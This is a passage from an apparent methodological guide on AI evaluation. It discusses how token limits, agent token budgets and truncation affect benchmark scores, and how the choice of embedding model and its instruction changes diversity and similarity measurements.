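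Under a token limit, the usual length of a model's replies can matter more than the number of tokens the task needs. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) lowered the limit for Qwen3-4B from about 8,000 tokens to 2,048 on four reasoning benchmarks. Average accuracy fell from 62.4% to 31.9%, and 93.3% of the replies hit the limit. Two versions of the model that the researchers had trained to be concise scored 61.0% and 62.3% while writing about 2,000 tokens. The original model therefore had enough room to solve these problems but did not shorten its replies to fit.

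A token limit that is too low can make reasoning look harmful. In *When are likely answers right?* (2026), switching on Qwen3's thinking mode lowered scores on three of six datasets. The researchers attribute this mostly to the token limit, which they had kept unchanged because of their computing budget.

There is no standard way to correct scores when a token limit cuts reasoning short. *Broken Chains* (2026) gave four models only a fraction of the tokens they needed on competition maths problems. With 10% of the tokens, Grok got 83% right, while the OpenAI and DeepSeek models got none. Gemini scored 67% without reasoning and 17% when the limit cut its reasoning short. The paper suggests that unfinished reasoning can mislead a model. A simpler possibility is that Gemini often ran out of tokens before answering, which would produce the same figures.

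### Limits the evaluator didn't set

Requesting a high limit doesn't guarantee that the model gets it. Epoch AI ran open models through different hosting companies. SiliconFlow, Friendly and Cerebras cut replies off below the limit it had requested. AtlasCloud, Mancer and Fireworks (reached through the intermediary OpenRouter) sometimes returned empty or incomplete replies before the limit. A few replies also ran into a ten-minute timeout, which acts as a stricter token limit on slower hosts.

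An evaluator who checks only whether replies reached the requested limit will miss those the host cut off earlier. Evaluators can look for these by checking the length of every reply that has no final answer. If many of them stop at the same length, well below the requested limit, the host probably has a limit of its own.

In other cases the model is at fault. Epoch AI occasionally saw a model repeat part of its reply until it ran out of tokens. A higher limit would only produce more repetition, so it is reasonable to mark such a reply wrong.

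*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes a quick way to find where truncation might matter. For each of nine models and each category of test, the researchers multiplied the truncation rate by the gap in pass rate between finished and cut-off replies. By the formula above, the product is how much the score would change if the cut-off replies had passed as often as the finished ones. For example, if 10% of replies are cut off and their pass rate is 30 points lower than that of finished replies, the product is three points.

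Only one combination, Qwen3-30B-A3B on one category, exceeded the researchers' threshold of four points. It reached ten points, and the replies showed that the model had got stuck producing endless accent marks. The calculation identifies which results to check, but finding out whether more tokens would help still requires reading the replies.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size, which they took as evidence of a fundamental limit on how these models reason. Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that most of the failures came from the design of the test, including its token limits.

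The best-known puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player has to move the top n − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and then move the n − 1 back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2^n − 1 moves. The models had to list every move, and Lawsen estimates that each takes about 10 tokens.

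| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Could a 64,000-token limit explain a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | Not by itself |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | Not by itself |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Yes, if the reasoning is long |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | Yes, the list doesn't fit |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Yes, the list doesn't fit |

No model could have listed the moves for 15 disks within 64,000 tokens, so a failure there isn't evidence about its reasoning. But most of the models collapsed before nine disks. Even if a model wrote out the whole list while reasoning and again as its answer, nine disks would take only about 10,000 tokens.

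The first version of Lawsen's reply attributed the early collapse to the token limit. It assumed that a model must write out the full list of moves again at every step, which would use up 64,000 tokens at six or seven disks. Commenters pointed out that models don't do this, and the second version drops the assumption.

The second version is that the models chose to stop. In an informal rerun posted on Twitter, a model wrote that it was stopping to avoid making the answer too long. The Decoder reports that Apple also found the models used fewer tokens on the hardest puzzles, which fits this explanation, since a model that kept running into the limit would use all the tokens available. Apple saw the drop as a sign of a fundamental limitation, and Lawrence Chan, of the evaluation group METR, saw it as good judgment about a tedious task, but on either reading the token limit didn't stop the models.

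Occasional token errors could also cause a sudden collapse. If a model has a 0.999 probability of getting each token right and never corrects itself, it has an 8% chance of producing a perfect list of moves for eight disks (0.999^2550) and almost none for ten. Lawsen objects that this kind of argument leaves out a model's ability to notice its limitations and adapt. That is a fair objection to calling failure inevitable, but token errors may still have caused some of the failures.

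Lawsen points out that another puzzle, River Crossing, has no solution from size six upwards when the boat holds three. Apple's scorer still marked the models wrong for not solving it, so those failures had nothing to do with token limits or reasoning.

Lawsen also asked four models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks. They did very well with fewer than 5,000 tokens, although there were too few trials for a reliable estimate. This shows that the models can write the method as a program, but not that they can carry it out for thousands of steps. The program is also a standard textbook exercise that was surely in their training data.

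According to The Decoder, Lawsen later said that the reply was a joke filled with errors. In a post that Kellogg (2025) quotes in *Bluesky Thread*, Lawsen called it "obvious satire" that many readers had taken seriously. The AI model Claude Opus had written most of it. Still, its claims about the number of moves and the impossible puzzles are easy to check. The rest of the dispute would be much easier to settle with a record of how long each failed model output was and why it ended.

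### Token budgets for agents

An agent's model has to process the whole conversation so far at every step, so evaluators usually limit the total tokens used in a run, including input tokens. This limit can be in the millions. If an agent reaches it before finishing, a pass-or-fail scorer gives no credit, even if the agent has completed most of the task.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied the effect of token limits most thoroughly. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular reran some of their hacking tests with much larger token budgets than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, and newer models gained more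 than older ones.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, extended this to other subjects. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. The software summarised old parts of the conversation when it got too long, and the models could submit up to 999 answers. The table shows how much the score rose beyond the budget that published tests typically use:

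| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

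The two large gains are uncertain. They varied greatly between models, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is between one and two problems per model.

A larger budget also let the models make more guesses. A run counted as solved if any of its answers was correct, even when the model got no feedback on which one. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget raised scores by 15.5 points with feedback on each answer and by 8.3 points without it. McFadyen and colleagues also scored the runs without feedback by their first or last answer. Scores fell on most benchmarks, but they report that the effects of a larger budget stayed the same. Someone who asks a model a question once and takes its final answer should expect lower accuracy than a score based on the best of many attempts.

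The measured gain also depends on the starting budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of this work, reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks from raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The gains in the table are tiny because it starts from the upper end of the budgets that published tests already use, and most of the improvement on software tasks comes before that point. An evaluator with a budget of 7 million tokens would see nearly all of the improvement that one with 1 million would miss.

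### Why larger budgets help newer models most

Long tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts them off first. For example, AISI's simulated network attack "The Last Ones" would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Newer models lose credit for some long tasks they could have completed with a larger budget, whereas older models would fail most of these tasks anyway.

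The token limit affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. AISI measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has an 80% chance of completing. One recent model's time horizon on hacking tasks was about 40 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and four hours with 50 million. Across the past year's models, the trend in time horizon was about 60% steeper with the larger limit. Using the same limit for years keeps tests consistent, but it may make progress look slower than it is.

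McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved a larger share of the tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis, and succeeded more consistently on all but HealthBench. On three benchmarks (the hacking tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench), the increase in the share solved was clearly larger for harder tasks. Efficiency improved less uniformly, and on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam newer models didn't clearly need fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve.

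Scores also depend on how an agent's budget is divided between runs. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs with the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the budget raised the average from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, splitting barely helped, and the three newest models tested there did worse than with one long run.

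Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) varied the number of attempts instead of their length in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*. Four open models wrote up to 5,000 solutions to each part of the problems from a programming olympiad. Qwen3-235B beat gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-R1-0528 when each wrote fewer solutions, but it gained less from additional ones, so its rank depended on how many solutions the models wrote. Each model had the longest token limit its design allowed, 64,000 for DeepSeek and 120,000 for the others, so even this ranking compares models with different limits.

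### When more tokens don't help

All six models' scores on HealthBench levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and do little when feedback is weak. Without feedback, models that made more attempts at HealthBench's medical questions often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

Long reasoning isn't a reliable sign of a good answer. Samadi and colleagues scored 277 out of 600 when they submitted the solutions with the longest reasoning, compared with 300 when they chose solutions at random. Length became useful only after they had grouped the solutions by behavior and ranked the groups.

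Guedes de Souza and Panisson found that between 4% and 26% of questions, depending on the model and benchmark, went from right to wrong at some point as the limit rose. They call this overthinking, but their method makes that explanation unlikely. They ran the models at temperature 0 and set the limit in the software, not in the model's input. A reply that finishes within 1,024 tokens should therefore be identical with a limit of 2,048. Yet even with cut-off replies excluded, Llama-3-8B went from right to wrong on 19% of the GPQA-Diamond questions.

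The likely cause is that runs at temperature 0 are not perfectly repeatable. Verma found that changing only the attention backend, the code that handles part of the model's arithmetic, altered the text for 39% to 55% of prompts. Random differences would also explain why the affected questions were rarely the same for two models.

### Choosing a limit and reporting it

The first step is to save the length of every reply and the reason it ended, which most interfaces return automatically. The evaluator can report the truncation rate next to each score, separately for each model and benchmark. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, warns that a rate pooled over several benchmarks hides the benchmarks where the limit matters. For agents, the equivalent is the share of runs that use up the budget. When McFadyen and colleagues ran agents without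 feedback, this share was 34% on TerminalBench and under 8% on the other four benchmarks.

An evaluator can choose a limit by first running a trial with a generous one. *DiffAdapt* (2025) first allowed about 32,000 tokens and recorded the longest reply from each model on each benchmark. For Qwen3-4B, this was about 1,500 tokens on GSM8K and 18,000 on a set of competition problems, so a single limit would be either much higher than GSM8K needs or far too low for the competition problems. It is sensible to set the limit somewhat above the longest trial reply, because a larger test will probably produce longer ones. The extra room usually costs little, because evaluators pay for the tokens a model writes, not for the limit.

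The score should also have stopped rising. In Verma's test, doubling the limit from 512 to 1,024 tokens added only 1.1 points. McFadyen and colleagues use a stricter rule for agents, treating a curve as level if its final slope is less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens, or less than 0.3 points for the last doubling. A level curve can still be misleading if something other than the token limit stops the agent, such as a timeout or a step limit. In their own tests, the software ended a run after three consecutive answers with the same meaning, and this rule ended over 90% of the unsolved runs on three benchmarks.

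If the score is still rising at the largest token limit the evaluator can run, the evaluator should publish the whole curve and describe the last point as a lower bound. A single set of runs can supply every point on the curve. McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded, then counted the successes within each limit. Guedes de Souza and Panisson could likewise have generated 8,068 replies instead of 56,476 and scored each reply as cut off at every limit, which would also have removed the random differences between runs.

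Sometimes researchers discover the problem only after the main run. *CleanScore* (2026) tests whether models do better on a benchmark's public questions than on fresh ones, which would suggest that they had memorised the public ones. The registered plan set a limit of 320 tokens, which cut off 41% of the replies from one Qwen model and 30% from another. Both models also rarely used the required answer phrase. Before rerunning anything, the researchers logged a change to the plan, which was to raise the limit to 768 tokens, accept a second answer format, and report the new results next to the originals.

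They had also decided that a rerun was adequate only if the limit cut off at most 1% of replies. SmolLM2-1.7B missed this target, with 12 of its 600 replies (2%) cut off. Eleven of the 12 were replies to fresh questions, so even this low truncation rate would make memorisation look more likely.

### When a low limit is the right test

A low limit makes sense when the claim is about what a model can do within that limit. A company that needs an answer in two seconds, or can spend only a cent per question, has no use for a score that depends on 30,000-token replies. Counting an unfinished reply as wrong is then correct, because the user would get nothing from it. The claim should include the limit, as in "solves 80% of these problems within 1,000 tokens".

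Evaluators should tell the model about the token limit, or use its concise mode if it has one, when real users could do the same. Otherwise the test mostly measures the default length of the model's replies. The limit should also be in the unit that matters to the user. A thousand tokens can cost far more from one model than from another, so the limit should be in money if the user cares about cost.

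For agents, Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at each of three token budgets. With the smallest budget, attempts cost $1 each and five succeed, so each success costs $20. With the middle budget, attempts cost $4 each and 40 succeed, so each success costs $10. With the largest, attempts cost $10 each and 50 succeed, so each success costs $20 again. The middle budget has the lowest cost per success, but its 40% success rate understates what the agent can do, since the agent reaches 50% with the largest budget.

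That difference is especially important in tests of dangerous abilities. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. A test with a low token limit can show what someone with little money could do with the model, but not that the model is safe in the hands of someone with more. That person may not need much more, since AISI's hacking runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average.

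## Varying the embedding model and its instruction

The story test uses an embedding model to measure how varied the stories are. Another embedding model may give a different result for the same stories.

Embedding models also have their own benchmarks, because search engines and chatbots use them to find relevant documents. Many recent embedding models take a written instruction, which affects their scores much as a prompt affects a chat model's, so an evaluator testing an embedding model should check whether its score holds with a different instruction. An evaluator who instead uses an embedding model to score language models should check whether the conclusions hold with a different embedding model.

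### Why a threshold of 0.8 doesn't carry over

The usual measure of similarity between two vectors a and b is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2 + … + a_n b_n) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) the result is 24/25 = 0.96, and for (3, 4) and (5, 0) it is 15/25 = 0.6. Real embedding vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries.

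Developers train embedding models to give matching texts a higher similarity than texts that don't match. This mainly constrains the order of the similarities, so their general level can differ a lot between embedding models. Here are some invented numbers for two of them:

| Pair of stories | Embedding model X | Embedding model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Same story, reworded | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Same plot, different characters | 0.89 | 0.66 |
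| Same subject, different plots | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Different subjects | 0.71 | 0.12 |

X and Y rank the pairs in the same order. But an evaluator who counts every pair above 0.8 as a near-duplicate would find three with X and one with Y.

A threshold can also mislead with a single embedding model. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 replies per model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time", and measured similarity with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's replies to one request was above 0.8. Replies to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, which makes 0.8 look very high. However, Jiang and colleagues caution that unrelated replies are only a reference for the scale.

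Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked for a better reference. They had a language model label each reply's main idea, then measured the similarity between replies to the same request that expressed different ideas. The median was 0.70, and 20% of these pairs were above 0.8. With clusters of vectors instead of labels, the median was 0.72 and 32% were above 0.8. A metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief can therefore pass the 0.8 threshold just because both are short metaphors about time.

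Some repetition remains after this correction. Jiang and colleagues report that 61% of pairs were above 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for different ideas, but the ratio is rough because the 61% seems to be based on averages within one model, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues counted single pairs from a pool of 43 models.

The safest option is to avoid thresholds and compare averages. An evaluator who needs a threshold should set it separately for each embedding model, using human-labelled pairs. For instance, they could choose the value that only 5% of pairs with different plots exceed.

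### What can change in an embedding scorer

Swapping the embedding model is the most obvious ablation, but an embedding scorer has several other settings:

- Size. Developers often release small, medium and large versions of the same embedding model.
- Layer and pooling. The network computes a vector for every token at every layer, and pooling combines them into one, for example by averaging them or by taking the last token's vector.
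- Maximum input length. The embedding model ignores any text beyond it.
- Instruction. Some embedding models expect a sentence before the text that describes the task.
- Unit of text. The evaluator can embed a whole reply at once or each sentence separately.

The layer and pooling method are usually best kept fixed. The developer trained the embedding model with one kind of pooling, and another kind may stop it from working properly. Varying them is worthwhile only when the evaluator builds vectors from a network that wasn't trained to produce embeddings.

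The first thing to check is the embedding model's maximum input length. The popular open model all-mpnet-base-v2 truncates input to 384 tokens by default, or roughly 300 English words. Two 600-word stories with the same first half and different endings would get identical vectors. Truncation can also spoil an ablation of continuation length, because the score would stop changing after 384 tokens and the evaluator might conclude that the rest of the text makes no difference.

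The evaluator also has to decide what to calculate from the vectors. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 measures of diversity in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences with known differences, such as sets drawn from 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 topics, and checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. The most common measure, which the story test also uses, is the average distance between all pairs. This measure was poor at detecting both a larger number of topics and a more even spread across topics with MiniLM, a small embedding model, but did reasonably well at both with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. With an E5 model of similar size, it was good at detecting evenness but poor at detecting the number of topics.

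Most of the other findings held across these three embedding models. The best measure overall was graph entropy, which is calculated from a network that links the texts. The benchmark contains single sentences, so the measures may rank differently for whole stories, but adding a second measure to the story test would take almost no extra effort.

Clustering adds more choices. Jiang and colleagues plotted the replies about time in two dimensions and saw two main groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues ran three clustering methods on 2,150 of the original team's replies to this request and found 42, 5 and 4 clusters. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own data, two dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation, so a two-dimensional plot leaves out most of it. According to the labels, 90% of the original replies used the river and about 3% used weaving. Labeling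 the ideas in a set of replies is probably a better way to find how many there are than counting clusters.

### One study in three embedding spaces

The most thorough check of an embedding scorer comes from Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*. They tested whether language models repeat themselves more than people do, and whether this is true outside English. They took 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages, each with about three answers by different people, and had 23 open models answer every prompt 50 times, for a total of 448,500 replies.

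They first scored the replies with text-embedding-3-small, then re-embedded them all with two other models, BGE-M3 and Qwen3-Embedding. BGE-M3 is derived from an older multilingual network unrelated to any of the language models in the study. Qwen3-Embedding is related to the Qwen models, which were among those tested. Both embedding models can process the longest reply in full.

They also used a measure that needs no embedding model. It is the number of four-character runs that two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either. For example, "river" contains "rive" and "iver", and "rivers" contains those two and "vers", so the overlap is 2/3. The table gives the average similarity between two replies from the same model and between two people's answers to the same prompt.

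| Measure | Same model | Different people | Gap | Correlation with the first measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.857 | 0.657 | 0.200 | – |
| BGE-M3 | 0.870 | 0.727 | 0.143 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.866 | 0.666 | 0.200 | 0.93 |
| Four-character overlap | 0.275 | 0.133 | 0.141 | 0.71 |

The last column shows how closely each measure's ranking of the gaps matched the first measure's across all 299 combinations of model and language.

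The gap was positive in every language with every measure, so the choice of embedding model changed its size but not its direction. With BGE-M3 the gap shrank by more than a quarter, mostly because the average similarity between human answers rose from 0.657 to 0.727. A threshold of 0.7 would therefore count the average pair of human answers as similar with BGE-M3 but as different with the other two embedding models. The character gap (0.141) can't be compared with the BGE-M3 gap (0.143) because the two measures have different scales.

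The models' replies were about four times as long as the people's answers. Davey and colleagues cut every text to 500 characters and repeated the character measure and, on a fifth of the replies, the BGE-M3 measure. The gaps barely changed.

The order of the languages was much less stable. Basque had the smallest gap with every measure. For the other 12 languages, the embedding models agreed fairly well with one another, with rank correlations between 0.76 and 0.85, but the character measure gave a largely different order (a rank correlation of 0.38, which could be chance). The character measure may be a bad way to compare languages, because four characters carry much more meaning in Chinese than in Spanish, so the disagreement doesn't prove that the embedding models are wrong. Still, the results don't show which languages besides Basque have large or small gaps.

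Davey and colleagues didn't run these checks on the more interesting claim, that different models give similar answers to one another. Comparing one model's repeated replies with answers from several people is a little unfair, because one person answering 50 times would also repeat themselves. Comparing different models with different people is fairer, but that gap was only 0.093, and they measured it with just one embedding model, text-embedding-3-small. BGE-M3 shrank the gap in the single-model comparison by 0.057, so it would be good to know how it affects this one.

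Some errors persist whichever embedding model is used. Output from the smallest Gemma models looked very varied in Japanese and Basque, but when the researchers read it, they found that much of it was incoherent. Incoherent texts can still differ from one another, so embeddings can correctly show variety even when the output is nonsense.

### Same pattern, different verdict

Changing the embedding model can preserve the general pattern of results but still change the conclusion. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, developed a test for whether changing a prompt changes a model's answers. They collect many answers to the original prompt and many to the changed one, then compare the similarities among the original answers with the similarities between original and changed answers. If the change has no effect, the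 two sets of similarities should look alike. To check whether a difference could be due to chance, they repeatedly shuffle the answers between the two groups and count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one.

One experiment added a role, such as "Act as a doctor", to a health question. Medical roles were expected to leave the answers unchanged, and other roles to change them. These are the effect sizes for six of the eight roles with four embedding models. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

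| Role | Ada | Jasper | Stella | Kalm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.21 | 0.07* | 0.07* | 0.03* |
| Medical supervisor | 0.17 | 0.09* | 0.08* | 0.05* |
| Comedian | 0.24 | 0.36* | 0.31* | 0.23* |
| Robot from the future | 0.26* | 0.04* | 0.04* | 0.05* |
| Reviewer for an AI conference | 0.28* | 0.14* | 0.13* | 0.13* |
| Child | 0.33* | 0.48* | 0.41* | 0.35* |

The child role has the largest effect with all four embedding models, which partly supports Rauba and colleagues' conclusion that the relative pattern is quite consistent. But the robot role falls from third of the eight roles with Ada to seventh with Jasper. More importantly, none of the four medical roles had a significant effect with Ada, while all four did with each of the other embedding models. The Ada column is identical to the results for GPT-3.5 in the main experiment, where the lack of significant effects was part of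 the evidence that larger models are stable under medical roles. With any of the other three embedding models, the GPT-3.5 results would have been evidence against that stability.

The effects of the medical roles may still be too small to matter to a patient. Someone has to read the answers to judge this, because it can't be determined from the numbers. An effect of 0.03 is significant with Kalm, but one of 0.24 isn't with Ada.

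Other uses of embeddings are much less sensitive. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) had models answer multiple-choice questions by writing out the chosen option in full, then used an embedding model to find the option closest to what the model wrote. They report that neither the embedding model nor the similarity function made a significant difference. That isn't surprising, because the scorer only has to rank a few options, without applying a threshold, and the written answer is usually close to one of them.

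Judging whether an answer is correct is harder without a list of options. In *SMILE*, Kendre, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that "The cat is on a chair" and "The cat is under a chair" are similar sentences with incompatible meanings. Their scorer combines the similarity of whole sentences with a check for the key words of the correct answer. Larger models improved it only marginally on a test set of 225 answers that four of the team had marked. For short factual answers, what the scorer compares seems to matter more than the size of its model.

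### Stability and validity

When several embedding models agree, the result is stable. But they may all be measuring the wrong thing, because developers train them on similar data, mostly to find texts about the same subject.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checked embedding similarity against human judgement. Eight people rated how similar the replies in each of 90 pairs were in meaning and in form, with three ratings per pair. Similarity between whole-reply embeddings had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the ratings of meaning. Matching the replies sentence by sentence with the same embedding model raised the correlation to 0.61. Simple counts of shared words also did better than whole-reply embeddings, at 0.53 and 0.54. For form, the correlation was 0.14, which could be due to chance.

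With only 90 pairs, these figures are imprecise, and the true value behind 0.42 could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6. The researchers had also edited some replies to change their form but not their meaning. Still, they got similar results when they used two other embedding models to repeat their analysis of which text features embeddings capture. All three models largely missed differences in length and layout that the raters noticed, so switching between them would not have revealed the problem.

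Measuring whole replies instead of sentences can reverse a conclusion. Qiu and colleagues compared open models that five developers released between 2024 and 2026. The average distance between different models fell by 10% when measured by whole replies, which suggests that the models are converging. It rose by almost 10% when measured by sentences with the same embedding model. The human ratings support the sentence measure more, but not strongly enough to show which measure is right.

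Schaeffer and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they tried to make models' metaphors more varied by telling the models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery. The effective rank of the vectors, which is roughly the number of directions in which they spread out, rose from 44 to 120, and a second embedding model gave broadly similar results. But when a language model labelled the ideas in the metaphors, the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The labels are also limited, because the labeller couldn't classify around 40% of the new metaphors, compared with 20% of the old ones. The most common idea did become less dominant, so the instruction had some effect, but a smaller one than the near-tripling of the effective rank suggests.

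An embedding model can also be unsuited to what a test measures. Su, Wegmann and colleagues included one trained to recognise writing style, and it couldn't detect differences in the range of topics. A model like that doesn't belong in the story test's grid.

### What a good ablation needs

A sensible plan for the story test has three parts.

The evaluator should first choose two or three embedding models that were built from different networks. Three sizes of model from one developer are a weak test because they probably share training data and weaknesses. The evaluator should look up which network each embedding model started from and include at least one unrelated to the language models being compared. Each embedding model should accept the longest story in full and measure meaning.

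The second is a measure that doesn't use embeddings. Character overlap is easy to compute and works in any language, but it mainly detects repeated wording. If the claim is about plots, labels are better. A person or a judge model summarizes each story's plot in a few words, and the evaluator counts how often the most common plot appears. *One Model, Many Modes* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) combines several kinds of measure, reporting strong results on word-based measures, embedding measures and a judge model's ratings for a method of getting more creative answers.

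The third is a sample of pairs that people have rated for similarity without knowing which model wrote them. The sample should cover the whole range of similarity and include pairs on which the embedding models disagree. About 300 pairs are enough to estimate a correlation near 0.4 to within roughly 0.1. The measure that agrees best with the ratings deserves the most weight, and the evaluator should decide on that rule before comparing the language models.

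The two language models write 10,000 stories across five prompts and two temperatures. At 400 tokens each, that is 4 million tokens. Embedding them would cost much less than the human ratings. At the January 2025 prices that Rauba and colleagues list, it would cost 8 cents with text-embedding-3-small and 52 cents with text-embedding-3-large.

The evaluator should check whether model A leads on every measure. They should also compare the size of its lead with the variation between subjects, because raw differences in cosine similarity aren't comparable across embedding models. If A leads with every embedding model but not on plot labels, the evaluator should claim that its stories differ more in wording or general content, not that it invents more plots.

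### When the embedding model is under test

The best-known benchmark for embedding models is MTEB, a large collection of tasks with a public leaderboard. Many of the models near the top take an instruction before the text, such as "Classify the sentiment of this tweet:". MTEB runs each model with one instruction per task, which the model's submitter can supply.

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, tested how much this instruction matters, using six open embedding models and 11 English datasets: three for search, three for classification, two for clustering and three for judging sentence similarity. Three language models wrote instructions for each dataset, and the researchers removed near-duplicates, which left 38 to 45 per dataset. They ran every embedding model with every instruction and compared the results with the leaderboard scores.

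The measure of sensitivity was the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean. A model that averages 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.03 has a coefficient of 5%. Each model's median across datasets was between 2% and 6%, so the instruction had a moderate effect on a typical dataset. But for the three BGE models, the coefficient reached 30% to 45% on some datasets.

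Changing the instruction can sharply lower an embedding model's score on a task. On Touché, which tests finding arguments about controversial questions, the smallest BGE model scored 0.576 with its default instruction and 0.009 with one that named the competition the dataset came from. A user is unlikely to write that instruction, but multilingual-e5-large scored only 0.131 on FEVER, which tests finding evidence for a claim, with the natural instruction "Encode this text for retrieval:". The best scores of the other five models on FEVER were all between 0.86 and 0.89.

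The default instruction can also be a bad choice. The BGE models use "Represent this sentence for searching relevant passages:" for every task, even classifying tweets. On that task, the middle-sized BGE model scored 0.417 with the default, its worst result, and 0.518 with "Label this example:".

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen then asked how far instructions could change the leaderboard. They ranked the models by counting how many others each one beat on each dataset, and repeated the calculation 1,000 times with random samples of the datasets and instructions. The table shows each model's average rank when every model has its default instruction, when only that model gets its best instructions, and when it gets its best and all the others get their worst.

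| Model | All defaults | Its best, others' defaults | Its best, others' worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| KaLM | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.00 |
| multilingual-e5-large | 3.01 | 3.01 | 1.01 |
| BGE large | 4.05 | 3.90 | 1.06 |
| BGE base | 5.35 | 4.38 | 1.14 |
| BGE small | 5.58 | 4.24 | 1.17 |

In the last column, any of the six models can come first, including the one that is normally last. This requires one party to pick the instructions for every model, as a company might when it publishes a comparison of its own model with its rivals. It can't happen on the public leaderboard, where developers choose instructions only for their own models. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen present it as an upper limit on manipulation.

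The middle column is closer to what a developer could do on the leaderboard, and its rank changes are much smaller. The two smaller BGE models gain about one place, and the top three don't move. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen write that BGE large rises from fifth to third in this scenario, overtaking multilingual-e5-large. In the resampled results it usually comes fourth either way, so the reported rise is weak evidence of a change in rank. Most of the instability comes from giving the competitors bad instructions.

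They also found that most models' published scores are above the median for the instructions they tried, and compare this to researchers reporting only their most favourable analysis, perhaps without realising it. A more innocent possibility is that developers trained their models with the default instructions, which should then beat most others even if nobody picked them for their scores. In that case, a user who follows the documentation would get the published score, and only a user who writes their own instruction would do worse.

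The study has other limits. None of the models has more than 0.6 billion parameters, and larger models may be steadier. Half of the models tested belong to one family, which also produced the most extreme variation. One author checked 100 of the roughly 450 instructions and found all of them acceptable, including some that contained the names of datasets. Instructions written by people gave similar results in most cases, but the researchers tried these only on the BGE models.

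Kostiuk and Enevoldsen recommend running benchmarks with several instructions and reporting the spread of scores. Someone choosing an embedding model for a real task can also try a few instructions on their own data, which sometimes raises the score by as much as 10 points.

The results also matter for scorers, because two of the similarity datasets, STS14 and STS15, test how well a model's similarities match human ratings, which is what the story test needs. All six models did best on both datasets with their default instruction. BGE small's score on STS14 fell from 0.818 to 0.562 when the instruction was "Text pair similarity assessment:", even though that wording seems to suit the task. An evaluator who uses an instruction-following model as a scorer should therefore start from its documented instruction, put the same instruction before every text, and check any alternative against the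 human-rated pairs before including it in the grid.

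## Analysing the results, with a worked example

After the runs, the evaluator has to draw a conclusion from a table of scores. Averaging the whole table can hide the most important result.

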